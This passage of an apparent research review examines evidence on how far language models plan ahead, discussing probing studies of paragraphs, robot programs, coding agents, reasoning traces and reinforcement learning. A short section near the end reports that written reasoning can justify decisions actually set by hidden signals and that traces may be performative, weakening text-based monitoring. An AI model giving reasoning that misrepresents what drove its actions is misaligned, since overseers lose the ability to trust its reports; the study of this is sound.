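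- **Linear map.** They trained a linear map from the saved states to the vector that a separate program, SONAR, uses to represent a whole passage. SONAR then turned the predicted vector back into text.

A third model scored how close each result came in meaning to the paragraph that Llama had actually written:

| Source of the text | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty context, no saved states | 0.20 |
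| Continuation from the saved states | 0.43 |
| Empty context plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the saved states | 0.55 |
| Full context, written again | 0.82 |

The states at the break thus carried about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens. They captured its subject better than its details. Another model, acting as judge, rated 76% of the paragraphs from the linear map as at least in a related field, against 4% for the empty context, but only 3% as sharing more than basic details with the original. Paragraphs produced by continuation were in a related field less often, at 43%, but 15% shared more than basic details.

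Unlike a probe, the continuation method is an intervention, and it shows that the states at a break can push a model towards a topic when it has no other context. In the original run, the model also had access to the prompt and everything written so far, so the experiment doesn't show how much the next paragraph depended on the state at the break.

The topic may also have come straight from the request. Most prompts in the dataset specified the kind of document, a title and a short list of topics to cover, so the model could take the next topic from that list.

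A second experiment suggests that this is roughly what happens. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. They applied the continuation method at each of the ten tokens before and after the paragraph break. Across 20 pairs, similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model plans relatively little in advance and mostly forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches that paragraph.

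The low scores before the break don't rule out an earlier plan. A state from the middle of a sentence about blockchain will mostly lead the model to continue about blockchain, even if the state also contains information about architecture. The method finds what the model is about to write next, so it could miss a plan stored for later.

Longer plans were harder to find. The researchers trained another linear map to predict an outline of the whole document from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The predicted outline matched the real one's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal detail with it in only 24%. Since the prompt usually gave the subject, this is weak evidence that a 3-billion-parameter model plans a whole document in advance.

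### Two operations ahead in a small program

Studies of code can use a stricter comparison, because a program has an exact state at every moment. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on programs for a robot that moves around a small grid. Each program has up to ten operations, such as "move" and "turn left", and follows five examples of the grid before and after the program runs. The training text never shows the grid in between.

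By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples. Jin and Rinard then ran each program one operation at a time and trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The best probe scored 82.3% for the current state, 79.2% for the state one operation later and 77.3% for two operations later, though the model had not yet written those later operations.

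A robot's state changes little in one or two operations, which makes these scores less impressive. Jin and Rinard calculated that a predictor which knew the true current state and assumed nothing changed would score 83.9% one operation ahead and 75.6% two ahead. The best probe scored lower than this at one operation and slightly higher at two. Their two weaker probes scored lower at both distances.

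The rule has an advantage because it starts from the exact current state, which the probe can only partly read. Jin and Rinard argue that the probe's slower decline shows that the model represents something about the operations to come. That seems fair, but the examples in the prompt also show where the robot has to finish. Near the end of a program, a hidden state that contains the destination would help a probe even if it contained none of the remaining moves.

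Their other control addresses the possibility that the hidden state holds only a list of operations, from which a probe might work out the robot's path by itself. They changed the meaning of the operations, so that "turn right" meant "move", for instance, and reran the same programs. They then trained new probes to predict the new paths from the old hidden states. If the states held only a list, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones, but the best score for two operations ahead fell from 77.3% to 65.6%. The model's states therefore reflect what the operations really do. However, each operation is one token, so the experiment reaches only two tokens ahead.

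### Up to 50 steps ahead in a coding agent

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* reports by far the longest range. Silva, Tu and Monperrus ran two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as agents on real software projects. At each step, the agent writes reasoning and a command, then reads the result. The tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified (500 tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (731 tasks). Each task has a project with a bug or a missing feature, and tests that a correct change must pass.

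The agents attempted each task up to ten times, which gave 22,714 sessions and 79,480 edits. After every edit, the researchers checked four properties of the code:

- whether it parses or compiles
- whether it passes the benchmark's tests, which they call full correctness
- whether fewer tests fail than at the start
- whether any test that passed at the start now fails

The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from five layers, at every fifth token the model wrote. They kept all sessions on the same task in the same split so that no probe could succeed by remembering a task. In predicting whether the code as it stood was fully correct, the best probes reached an AUC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna on both benchmarks. The middle layers gave the best results.

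Then they trained separate probes to predict the same properties up to 50 steps later. These are approximate AUCs for full correctness in Laguna:

| Program predicted | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 steps later | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 steps later | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Most of the fall comes in the first 25 steps, after which the curve is nearly flat. Qwen showed the same pattern. Silva and colleagues estimate that such predictions work over about 25 steps, a distance they call the latent programming horizon. Unlike a planning horizon, it doesn't require the state to prepare any particular content.

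The 50-step test requires 50 further steps after each hidden state, so it excludes the end of every session and all sessions shorter than 50 steps. Only 12,183 sessions reached 50 steps. A test limited to 15 steps ahead kept at least 90% of the sessions and showed the same pattern, with AUC rising as the edit came closer.

The median session had 36,000 tokens and 52 steps, or about 700 tokens per step. At that rate, 25 steps is roughly 17,000 tokens and 50 steps roughly 35,000, though these are estimates from two medians, not measured distances.

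Much of that text is probably output from tools, such as files and test results. The researchers saved 22.4 million hidden states, one for every fifth token the models wrote, which works out to about 4,900 written tokens per session. At that rate, the model itself writes only about 2,400 tokens in 25 steps, but this is still several times the 300 tokens between an import and the first call to the library.

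### What else could produce these scores

**The code may not have changed.** The median session had only two edits, and the label stays the same between edits. In a 60-step session with edits at steps 20 and 40, for example, one can look ten steps ahead from 50 of the steps, and for 30 of those the program is unchanged ten steps later. A probe can predict those future labels by reading the current one. At 25 steps ahead, an edit always intervenes in this example, but a failing program often still fails after an edit. In 38% of the real sessions, the agent made at most one edit, so the label could change at most once.

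**The probe may be detecting how far the session has progressed.** The starting code fails the benchmark's tests by design, so every position before the first edit is labeled "incorrect". Suppose half the positions come before the first edit, and the code is correct at 40% of the rest. A probe that detected only whether the agent had made an edit would then predict the current program's correctness with an AUC of 0.81. These proportions are invented, but the result is close to the highest AUCs in the study.

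For the current program, Laguna's AUC on SWE-Bench Pro was 0.73 over all sessions but 0.82 in the test that left out each session's last 50 steps. Session stage could also explain this, because the remaining positions come earlier, when the difference between "not yet edited" and "edited" matters more. Silva and colleagues attribute the increase to the different test set.

The probe may be detecting how hard a task is. Keeping each task in a single split stops it from memorising tasks, but hard tasks can still resemble one another. If an agent ended with correct code in 60% of sessions on one half of the tasks and 40% on the other half, a probe that recognised only which half a task was in would have an AUC of 0.60, which matches the result on SWE-Bench Pro at 50 steps. A task's difficulty is the same however far ahead the probe predicts, so it would also explain why the curve flattens out.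 The corresponding AUC on SWE-Bench Verified, 0.52, could be chance, because it is so close to 0.50 and rests on so few distinct tasks.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared several ways of predicting from a model's internal signals whether a finished program was correct. Predictors fitted on one benchmark carried over to another, largely because they identified difficult problems, on which the model tends to fail. They had limited ability to rank different programs for the same problem.

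A probe for difficulty would also transfer between benchmarks, and transfer is one of the main arguments for the coding-agent result. When Silva and colleagues moved their probes for full correctness from one benchmark to the other, the AUC fell by less than 0.09 at the best layers. They take this as a sign that the probes detect something real about programs.

**The compilation probe may rely on a surface feature.** On SWE-Bench Pro, a probe on Laguna's first layer predicted whether the code compiled with an AUC of 0.76, almost as high as the best layer's 0.78. The first layer holds little information beyond the current token, so the probe may have recognised the programming language. SWE-Bench Pro includes several languages, and its code fails to compile far more often than the mostly Python code in SWE-Bench Verified. Compilation probes trained on one benchmark performed at about chance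 on the other.

As a check, Silva and colleagues retrained their probes for current properties on randomly shuffled labels, and the AUC fell to 0.50. This rules out a fault that would make the probes score well with any labels. The explanations above all remain possible, because shuffling also breaks the labels' link to the current code, the stage of the session, the difficulty of the task and the language.

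Task difficulty alone can't explain the scores, because a score that depended only on the task would stay level instead of falling from 0.82 to 0.60. Unchanged code and session stage would both produce such a fall, but the scores may also partly reflect anticipation, especially over the first few steps. The published scores don't separate these contributions.

### Comparisons that could isolate a plan

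*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) distinguishes three claims that each need their own evidence: that the hidden state contains information about a possible future, that the model is actively working that future out, and that the information helps cause what the model does. A probe can provide evidence only for the first, and only if the researcher rules out simpler sources of the information, such as the prompt and the choice the model made.

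Sion's own experiments show how easily probe results can mislead. Models chose between paths in small worlds described in text, and a probe for where a path not taken would have led was right about both members of a matched pair in only 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline given only the text and the model's choice was right about both in 19.5%.

A later version had another problem, because a probe that identified the chosen path could get the answer by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds that differed in the path not taken but had identical model choices and identical states at the candidate paths. Accuracy was 52.1%, where chance was 50%. Sion doesn't conclude that such representations are absent, since a different probe might find them.

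For coding agents, five comparisons would help, and the existing sessions already contain most of the data:

1. **Repeat the current label.** Predict that the code will be as correct in 25 steps as it is now, as Jin and Rinard did for the robot.
2. **Use simple facts about the session.** Train a classifier on the step number, the number of edits so far, the latest test result and the programming language.
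3. **Use only the text.** Give a separate model the task and the log so far, and train it to predict the same labels. If it does as well as the probe, the hidden states have added nothing that a reader of the log couldn't infer.
4. **Compare sessions on the same task.** Take two sessions at the same step and with the same number of edits, only one of which later reaches correct code. Check how often the probe gives that one the higher score.
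5. **Test only changes.** Keep the positions where the code fails now and at least one edit lies ahead, and predict which of them lead to code that passes.

A probe that passed all five would be much more interesting than current ones, but it might still be detecting something other than a plan. For example, if two agents are working on the same task, one may already have opened the file that contains the bug. That agent's state would then predict success because it has made progress, whether or not it has prepared the edit.

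The resampling test proposed for import lines would show how well a probe could predict a later outcome. If an agent were run 100 times from the same point in a session, and half of the runs had correct code 25 steps later, no probe at that point could do better than chance at predicting whether the code would be correct.

A more basic limitation is that passing the tests doesn't show what the code contains. An agent may be likely to succeed at a task without having prepared any part of the solution. It would be better to predict specific later content, such as which function the agent will change or which library call it will use.

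*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) studies signals of correctness in finished code using pairs of programs that differ only in the fault that makes one of them wrong. A similar design could help in studying planning. Researchers could use pairs of requests that differ in a single requirement affecting only a late part of the program, then look for that difference in the hidden states long before the two programs diverge. They would still need to compare the probe with a text-only baseline, because the requirement itself is in the prompt.

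Even information that passes such a test may not affect what the model writes. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly updating a partly blank text instead of adding one token at a time. Probes could tell attempts that would pass from those that would fail, but they were not consistently better at this than the model's own confidence. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states did not reliably improve the code, and subtracting it made the code worse. That damage is weak evidence that the model uses the signal, because many kinds of disturbance make code worse.

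Silva and colleagues claim only that the information is present, and leave steering to future work. To test steering in an agent, researchers would have to steer the model at one early step, measure an edit many steps later, and repeat this over many sessions. Steering towards "correct" may also fail because that direction doesn't specify what to write. Steering towards a particular function or library would give researchers a definite change to look for in the later edit.

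## Where foresight runs short

A probe at the end of a prompt can often predict how long an answer will be or whether it will be right. Probes do much worse at predicting the answer itself when it takes several steps to work out. The clearest tests use models that reason in writing before they answer, because researchers can check at each token whether a probe can read the final answer yet.

### Looking for the answer during the reasoning

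Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, built a probe called Tele-Lens by adding a small trained network to the logit lens. For a hidden state h, it calculates:

adjusted state = GeLU(h × A) × B

token probabilities = softmax(adjusted state × output matrix)

A reduces the state to 256 numbers, and B expands it again. GeLU is a smooth function that pushes most negative numbers close to zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only A and B, while the output matrix is the model's own. Separate versions of the probe predict the model's final answer, the total length of its reasoning and each of the next eight tokens.

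The researchers probed Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks. That training made the smaller model's reasoning short and regular, so they treat that model as an upper limit on how much planning to expect.

Each of the twelve tasks has a small set of possible answers. Three tasks require an explicit procedure:

- **Parity.** Decide whether a given digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence.
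- **Cycle.** Decide whether a path connects two points, given a list of connections that form either one ring or two.
- **Subsum.** Find the last digit of the largest sum obtainable from a list without using two neighbouring numbers.

Five others are maths or logic problems, and four test knowledge and reading.

When the reasoning began, the probes did little better than guessing on the three procedural tasks. For Parity, the researchers followed the reasoning digit by digit as the model counted. These are the probabilities that the probe gave to the final answer, where guessing would give 0.50:

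| Digits left to count | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The remaining digit was already in the prompt, so the model could have read it through attention and finished the count early. If it did, the result was not in a form the probe could detect. On Cycle, too, the probe could detect the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or ring.

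Parity is a strict test because, when the target digit is common, a partial count barely helps to predict whether the final count will be even. In the two sequences that Xu, Yu and colleagues print, the target digit fills 18 of 41 places and 9 of 14. A model that had silently counted all but one of the digits would therefore score about 0.50, the same as a model that had counted none. The result rules out a finished answer in readable form, but the model may still have done part of the count.

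### Why the early signal is only a gist

Other tasks looked different. On multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonsenseQA) and academic subjects (MMLU), the probe's accuracy jumped within the first few tokens of reasoning. Qwen3-32B can also answer most of these questions with its reasoning switched off:

| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 46.8% | 80.9% |
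| Cycle | 45.4% | 96.6% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 49.0% | 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| MMLU | 78.8% | 91.4% |

Xu, Yu and colleagues call the early signal a gist, a rough impression that comes from matching the question to familiar patterns. Their main evidence is that, on almost every task, the early probe was less accurate than the model's direct answers, which were in turn less accurate than its reasoned ones. If the model had already worked through the problem internally, a probe of its early states should be about as accurate as the finished reasoning.

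That argument has a gap, because a probe can miss information that is present. A model told to answer at once also uses all its layers to compute the answer, whereas at the start of its reasoning it only has to produce an opening such as "Okay, let's see". A probe of the early state could therefore be less accurate than direct answering even if the model were able to compute more. The results on Parity and Cycle are stronger evidence for the researchers' view, because both the early probe and the direct answers were at chance.

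A gist can still be reliable enough to use. The researchers switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning whenever the probe was very confident within the first five tokens. This happened on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity problems, and it lowered average accuracy across the twelve tasks by only 0.03 percentage points.

The probes for upcoming tokens also had a short range. In the trained 7B model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. The decline came later on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning repeats a fixed pattern.

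Predictions of reasoning length were unreliable on most tasks. The exceptions were Parity and Subsum, where a longer input takes longer to process. On Cycle, reasoning length depends on how far apart the two points are, and the probe couldn't predict it well. This is another reason for caution about Dong and colleagues' finding that they could predict response lengths from prompts.

### Predicting success is not predicting the answer

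Several studies report strong signals much earlier in the reasoning, or before it starts. These signals predict whether the model will be right, not what it will answer, so they don't contradict the Parity result.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve problems from three maths collections. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would score 50%. Before the model wrote its first token, probes trained on its hidden states predicted whether it would succeed with 60% to 76.4% accuracy. A classifier based on BERT, an older language model, saw only the text of the problem and was 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points less accurate. The hidden states therefore gave the probes some information that BERT did not get from the text, though a stronger text classifier might have closed part of the gap.

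For Llama on Olympiad problems, the probe was as accurate before the first token (76.4%) as after the last (75.9%). One possible reason is that the model has the answer from the beginning. Afzal and colleagues tested this by interrupting Llama's reasoning and telling it to give its answer immediately. The table shows how many of 100 interrupted answers matched the one the model gave when it was left to finish:

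| Problems | Interrupted halfway | Interrupted at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions (AQuA) | 40 | 81 |
| Olympiad problems | 28 | 57 |
| Chinese school exams | 42 | 88 |

Halfway through an Olympiad problem, the model usually couldn't give its eventual answer, even though a probe could predict from the start whether it would succeed. Interrupting the model understates what it had worked out, since many answers differed from the eventual one even when almost all the reasoning was in place. But in all three collections, the model gave its eventual answer only about half as often when interrupted halfway as when interrupted 99% of the way through.

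Problem difficulty explains much of a similar result in David (2025), *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. After Qwen3-8B had produced just four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the model's answer to a maths problem would be correct, with an AUC of 0.84. The problems were split evenly between easy and hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Predicting from this easy/hard label alone would give an AUC of 0.77. Within each group, the probe's AUC fell to 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so it detected more than whether a problem was easy or hard.

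The probe may partly have detected how long a solution would be. David stopped every response at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 responses reached that limit. Some of the answers marked incorrect were probably unfinished, and a probe could predict those by detecting which problems need long solutions.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, probed six models at the end of the question, with no written reasoning. They subtracted the average hidden state for questions a model got wrong from the average for questions it got right. This difference gave a direction, and they scored new questions by how far their hidden states lay along it. A direction learned from trivia also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, where it beat classifiers that saw only the text. On the maths problems in GSM8K, it was close to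 chance. This shows that any sign of success at maths differs from the one for recalling facts, but the models may still have had one.

Whether a model will answer correctly can be predictable even when its answer isn't. Xu, Yu and colleagues left Parity, Cycle and Subsum out of a separate test of confidence measures because the length of the input already tracks uncertainty on those tasks. A probe that detected only the length of a Parity sequence could therefore help predict mistakes, but it would do no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was "even" or "odd".

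Other work looks for the answer itself and finds it well before the reasoning ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of each possible answer after every step of reasoning in several families of models. The models typically moved from passing guesses to one stable answer, often in a single step, and the remaining steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

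This fits the Parity result if the model finishes the necessary work early and then keeps writing. In one printed example, Qwen3-32B counts nine sevens, concludes that the number is odd, and then lists and counts them all again. The answer is available once the first count is done, long before the text ends.

### Measuring shared information

A trained probe can compute part of an answer itself rather than only reading it from the model's hidden states. *Internal Planning in Language Models* tries to avoid this problem by measuring how closely early and late hidden states vary together, without training anything to predict one from the other.

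The method summarises the hidden states at every position of the prompt, in all layers but the last, as a single code from a fixed list. An encoder network compresses the states into a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in the list, and a decoder learns to rebuild the states from that entry. A separate encoder does the same for the final-layer state at each later position, which determines the token written there. The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

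I = sum over code pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Suppose the early code is A or B equally often, and the later code is X or Y equally often. If A always occurs with X and B with Y, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the pairing holds 80% of the time, it is 0.28 bits. If the codes are unrelated, it is 0. The study divides each value by the largest in the same experiment, so its results show how the relationship between the codes changes with distance, not how much the model plans in absolute terms.

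The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on two artificial tasks. In one, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar in which neighbouring tokens strongly constrain each other. Shared information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that ten tokens later. It fell just as rapidly in a larger model with 300 million parameters.

In the other task, the model had to write a path between two points in a small graph. When it had to fill in two points between the start and the goal, the prompt's code shared more information with the choice of the later point than with that of the earlier one. With four points, shared information stayed comparatively high along the path. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

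The prompt itself offers a simpler explanation. Each graph contains two correct paths and one decoy. If all three leave the start but only the correct ones reach the goal, as in the study's printed example, there are three candidates for the first point and two for the last. A plain summary of the connections would then narrow down the last point more than the first, even if the model hadn't searched for a path. Mutual information can't distinguish such a summary from a plan, and the study presents it as a basis for comparison, not as a direct measure of planning.

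### Correct paths the model doesn't take

The researchers used the same graphs for a more specific test. For problems the model solved, they compared how much the prompt's code shared with the correct path the model did not write and how much it shared with the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the code shared more with that correct path than with the decoy.

| Points on the path | Training | Ratio | Paths solved |
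|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 | Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 | Several tokens at once | 1.82 | 85% |

Both the unused path and the decoy appear in the prompt, so a model that only stored the prompt should have a ratio near 1. The high ratios on short paths suggest that the hidden states distinguish routes that reach the goal from one that doesn't. The model may make part of this distinction without tracing any route, by marking the points listed beside the goal. On the longer paths, a model that followed one of the three routes at random would succeed about two-thirds of the time, so only the 85% score, not the 60% score, is evidence of a search.

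When a text has two correct continuations, next-token training should encourage a model to represent both, because it needs information about each to divide its probability between them. A hidden state can thus contain usable information about several continuations before the model selects one.

### Lists that become easier to predict

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) suggests that the planning horizon is short partly because a model's plans change as it writes. A human-written prompt differs in style from the model's own text, which leaves the model less certain what to write. The model starts from a general expectation about such tasks and revises its plan as its own output fills the context. Early hidden states then predict later tokens badly because they reflect a plan the model later abandons.

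To test this, they asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to keep guessing the heights of random adults in Britain. Each model wrote 69 lists of 60 numbers, always choosing the most probable token, and each list began with a different number. The researchers then fitted linear regressions that predicted a later number from the hidden states at an earlier token, at distances from 0 to 172 tokens (about 58 numbers). The fit fell sharply with distance.

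Yan and colleagues also fixed the distance at eight tokens, which reaches the third number ahead, and repeated the regression at each comma in the list. The fit improved as the list grew, and by the later positions the hidden states explained nearly 80% of the variation in that number for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen. The researchers conclude that the models settle on a plan and follow it more closely as they write more.

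The improvement may not reflect planning. A model that always chooses the most probable token can fall into a repeating pattern, and once a list repeats, its recent numbers make the next ones predictable. The even numbers that Hanna and Ameisen describe are predictable in the same way. Each regression at a fixed position also used only 69 examples but thousands of input values, and the researchers describe no test on lists left out of the fitting. Their regression method limits how many inputs it uses, but it could still overstate the fit.

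Their second experiment tested the explanation more directly. They gave the models 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and asked for more, then gave them only the 64 numbers they had generated and asked again. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own. Its early bias shrank in most conditions but grew slightly when the true average was −30. For Qwen, the difference was not statistically significant at any of the seven averages tested. The models' own text may therefore steady what they write, but the effect varies by model, and the researchers leave open whether it occurs in ordinary prose.

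### The kind of answer and the answer itself

How much computation the model needs to get from the prompt to the content explains these results better than distance in tokens does. A topic or a library may follow almost directly from the request, and some information about a paragraph's topic or a program's chance of success is readable hundreds of tokens early. A Parity answer depends on every digit, and the hidden states gave no readable sign of it one digit before the end of the count. Qwen3-32B did no better than chance when it had to answer without writing the count. The Depth Ceiling study found a similar limit, with models trained on star-shaped graphs discovering only a few hidden steps of search.

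A model's internal state can therefore indicate what kind of output is coming before the model has computed the output itself. It may indicate that the answer will be "even" or "odd", that the model will probably get it right, and that the reasoning will take about 40 lines, without favouring either answer. Similarly, the model's states early in writing a program could indicate that the code will use pandas, but not which column it will group by.

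Minimal changes to the prompt would help show whether a probe detects the computed answer or only the type of task. If a researcher replaces one matching digit in a Parity sequence with a non-matching one, the correct answer flips, but the length, difficulty and type of task stay the same. The probe's output should flip too if it detects the answer, and otherwise should hardly change. Pairs of coding requests that differ in one late requirement would extend the test to programs. These tests could still miss an answer that the model has only partly computed.

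### What this means for reading a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning is likely to tell an overseer most when the model needs those steps to reach its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier questions, probes could identify the final answer from the beginning, while a monitor that read only the text could not do so until later. On harder questions, the two improved at more similar rates. Models may also make simple choices of action before they write any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict at that stage whether a model would call a tool, and steering the signal they found reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning often justified the reversed decision, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence of what caused an action. Probes could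 supplement the text, but a flat reading doesn't prove that the model has not yet worked anything out. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a maths problem on which the measured probability of the answer jumped from 0 to 1 between two steps, and cautions that such readings may capture commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

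## What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning scores a whole response, so it can favour an early choice because the text after it turned out well. Pre-training never does this. The mathematics supports part of the claim that reinforcement learning therefore makes models plan, by building on whatever preparation pre-training left in them. The experiments support less of it, and few of them examine a language model's hidden states.

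### From matching the data to earning a reward

Suppose that, for some request, 60% of the scripts in the training text import pandas and 40% import csv. Pre-training then favours a probability of 0.6 for pandas and 0.4 for csv. Spreading probability to match the data is called hedging.

A model can plan and still hedge, since it may have to work out two correct continuations before it can divide its probability between them. Hedging does rule out commitment, in which the model concentrates its probability on one continuation and carries it through.

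Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Thinking into the Future*, criticize next-token generation for forcing a model to commit to a single choice at every step. Sampling does commit the text to one choice, but it leaves the model's probabilities as spread out as before. A model that gives pandas a probability of 0.6 and csv 0.4 may choose differently on the next run.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples complete scripts, and a grader gives each script y a reward R(y), say 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The basic method, the policy gradient, moves the parameters in this direction:

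average over sampled scripts of [(R(y) − m) × sum over tokens of the gradient of ln p(token given everything before it)]

Here m is the average reward. Every token in a script gets the same multiplier, so what happens on the last line affects the multiplier for the import on the first.

Suppose a model imports pandas in 60% of its scripts and csv in the other 40%, and that pandas scripts pass half the time and csv scripts pass 90% of the time. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. On average, a csv import gets a multiplier of 0.90 − 0.66 = +0.24 and a pandas import gets 0.50 − 0.66 = −0.16, so training raises the probability of csv.

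If a pandas script fails because of a badly written date check, training lowers the probability of everything in the script, including the import, which didn't cause the failure. Only averaging over many scripts separates the effect of the import from the effect of such errors. If scripts succeed at a rate of 0.5 with one choice and 0.9 with the other, roughly nine scripts of each kind are enough to make the difference twice its standard error. If the rates are 0.50 and 0.52, it takes about 5,000 of each. A reward for the whole response therefore mostly shapes early choices that strongly affect whether the response succeeds.

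The same formula also trains earlier hidden states. The gradient for a token at position 300 flows back through attention to the import line and the request, just as it does in pre-training. When a script passes, training strengthens the earlier computation that made its later tokens likely, including any preparation for library calls that the model already does.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model that prepares nothing in advance. Because training takes account of what follows the import, the model can learn a habit of writing `import csv` for this kind of request without preparing the code that comes after it.

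### How far the reward moves an early choice

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. If p0 is that model and p the new one, training maximises:

average reward − b × KL(p, p0)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[p(y) / p0(y)] over the new model's own scripts. It is zero if the two models are identical, and b sets how much it counts. Over all possible ways of assigning probability to scripts, the best is:

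p*(y) proportional to p0(y) × exp(R(y)/b)

With rewards of 0 and 1 and b = 0.2, a passing script becomes exp(5), or about 148, times more likely relative to a failing one. Adding up the scripts that start with each import gives:

pandas: 0.6 × (0.5 × 148.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 44.8

csv: 0.4 × (0.9 × 148.4 + 0.1 × 1) = 53.5

csv's share is 53.5 / 98.3, or about 0.54. That is a modest rise from 0.4 for a library that started out so much more reliable. The reason is that the later tokens improve as well. The new model's pandas scripts pass 99.3% of the time, so little is left to gain by avoiding pandas. The result looks quite different if training can change only the import:

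| What training can change | Probability of csv | Scripts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 0.40 | 66% |
| Only the import, no penalty | 1.00 | 90% |
| Only the import, with the penalty | 0.83 | 83% |
| The whole script, with the penalty | 0.54 | 99.7% |

If training can change the whole script and there is no penalty, any mixture of working pandas and csv scripts earns the full reward. So maximizing an outcome reward requires committing to one library only as long as the model can't make the other one work. Real training stops well short of these optima, at a point that depends on which parts of the script improve first.

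### Next-token probabilities that take in the future

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, use the same optimum to argue that next-token models can look ahead. An energy-based model gives each complete response a single score and turns the scores into probabilities. The optimum p* has exactly this form. A language model instead scores one token at a time, and the two give the same probabilities if:

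score of a token = its immediate reward + V(text including that token)

V(text) = ln(sum over possible next tokens of exp(score))

This is a case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. V takes into account every way the text could continue, so a token's score already includes the value of what could follow. For the script, with b put back in, V is 0.86 after the pandas import and 0.98 after csv. Multiplying each import's starting probability by exp(V/b) gives the same 0.54 as before.

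Blondel and colleagues prove that the conversion works in both directions. Training on next tokens, with the true text supplied at every position, therefore has the same optimum as training on whole sequences. They present this as an answer to Bachmann and Nagarajan, who blamed the training method for the failures on star-shaped graphs. Blondel and colleagues argue that the objective is sound but its minimum is hard to reach.

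The proof assumes that the model can represent any function and ignores the difficulty of learning one. The paper points out that a real model has to estimate V, which covers all possible futures, from the past text alone. The paper also checks the theory on tiny models with small vocabularies and short texts, where everything can be calculated exactly.

This theorem also doesn't establish that a model plans, because it concerns probabilities, not hidden states. A model can get V right by association, just as it can with the probability of an import.

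The theorem does undermine the idea that only short-sighted models hedge and only models trained on rewards look ahead. Perfect next-token probabilities already depend on what could come later in the text, and training on rewards changes which of those possible continuations count.

### Anchor spans and stock phrases

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning produces something like a plan comes from models that are now old. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of open models, with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward represents human preferences.

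The RLHF models were worse than the base models at predicting web pages, news and even chat data of the kind they had been adapted to. Further training on the target text didn't close the gap. On their own output, however, they spread probability less widely across possible next tokens, giving the most likely one an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

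Li and colleagues then sampled 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts. On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's responses to a prompt. They aligned the responses with a program biologists use for sequences, and looked for "anchor spans", stretches of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same place in at least 20% of the responses.

Asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, the RLHF model gave responses that shared several long spans in the same order, with varied text in between. The overlap was highest near the beginning and end of the responses. The base model's responses to a similar explanatory prompt shared no such spans. The sampling settings were chosen to give the two kinds of model similar overall variety, so the RLHF model's variety was mostly confined to the gaps between the spans.

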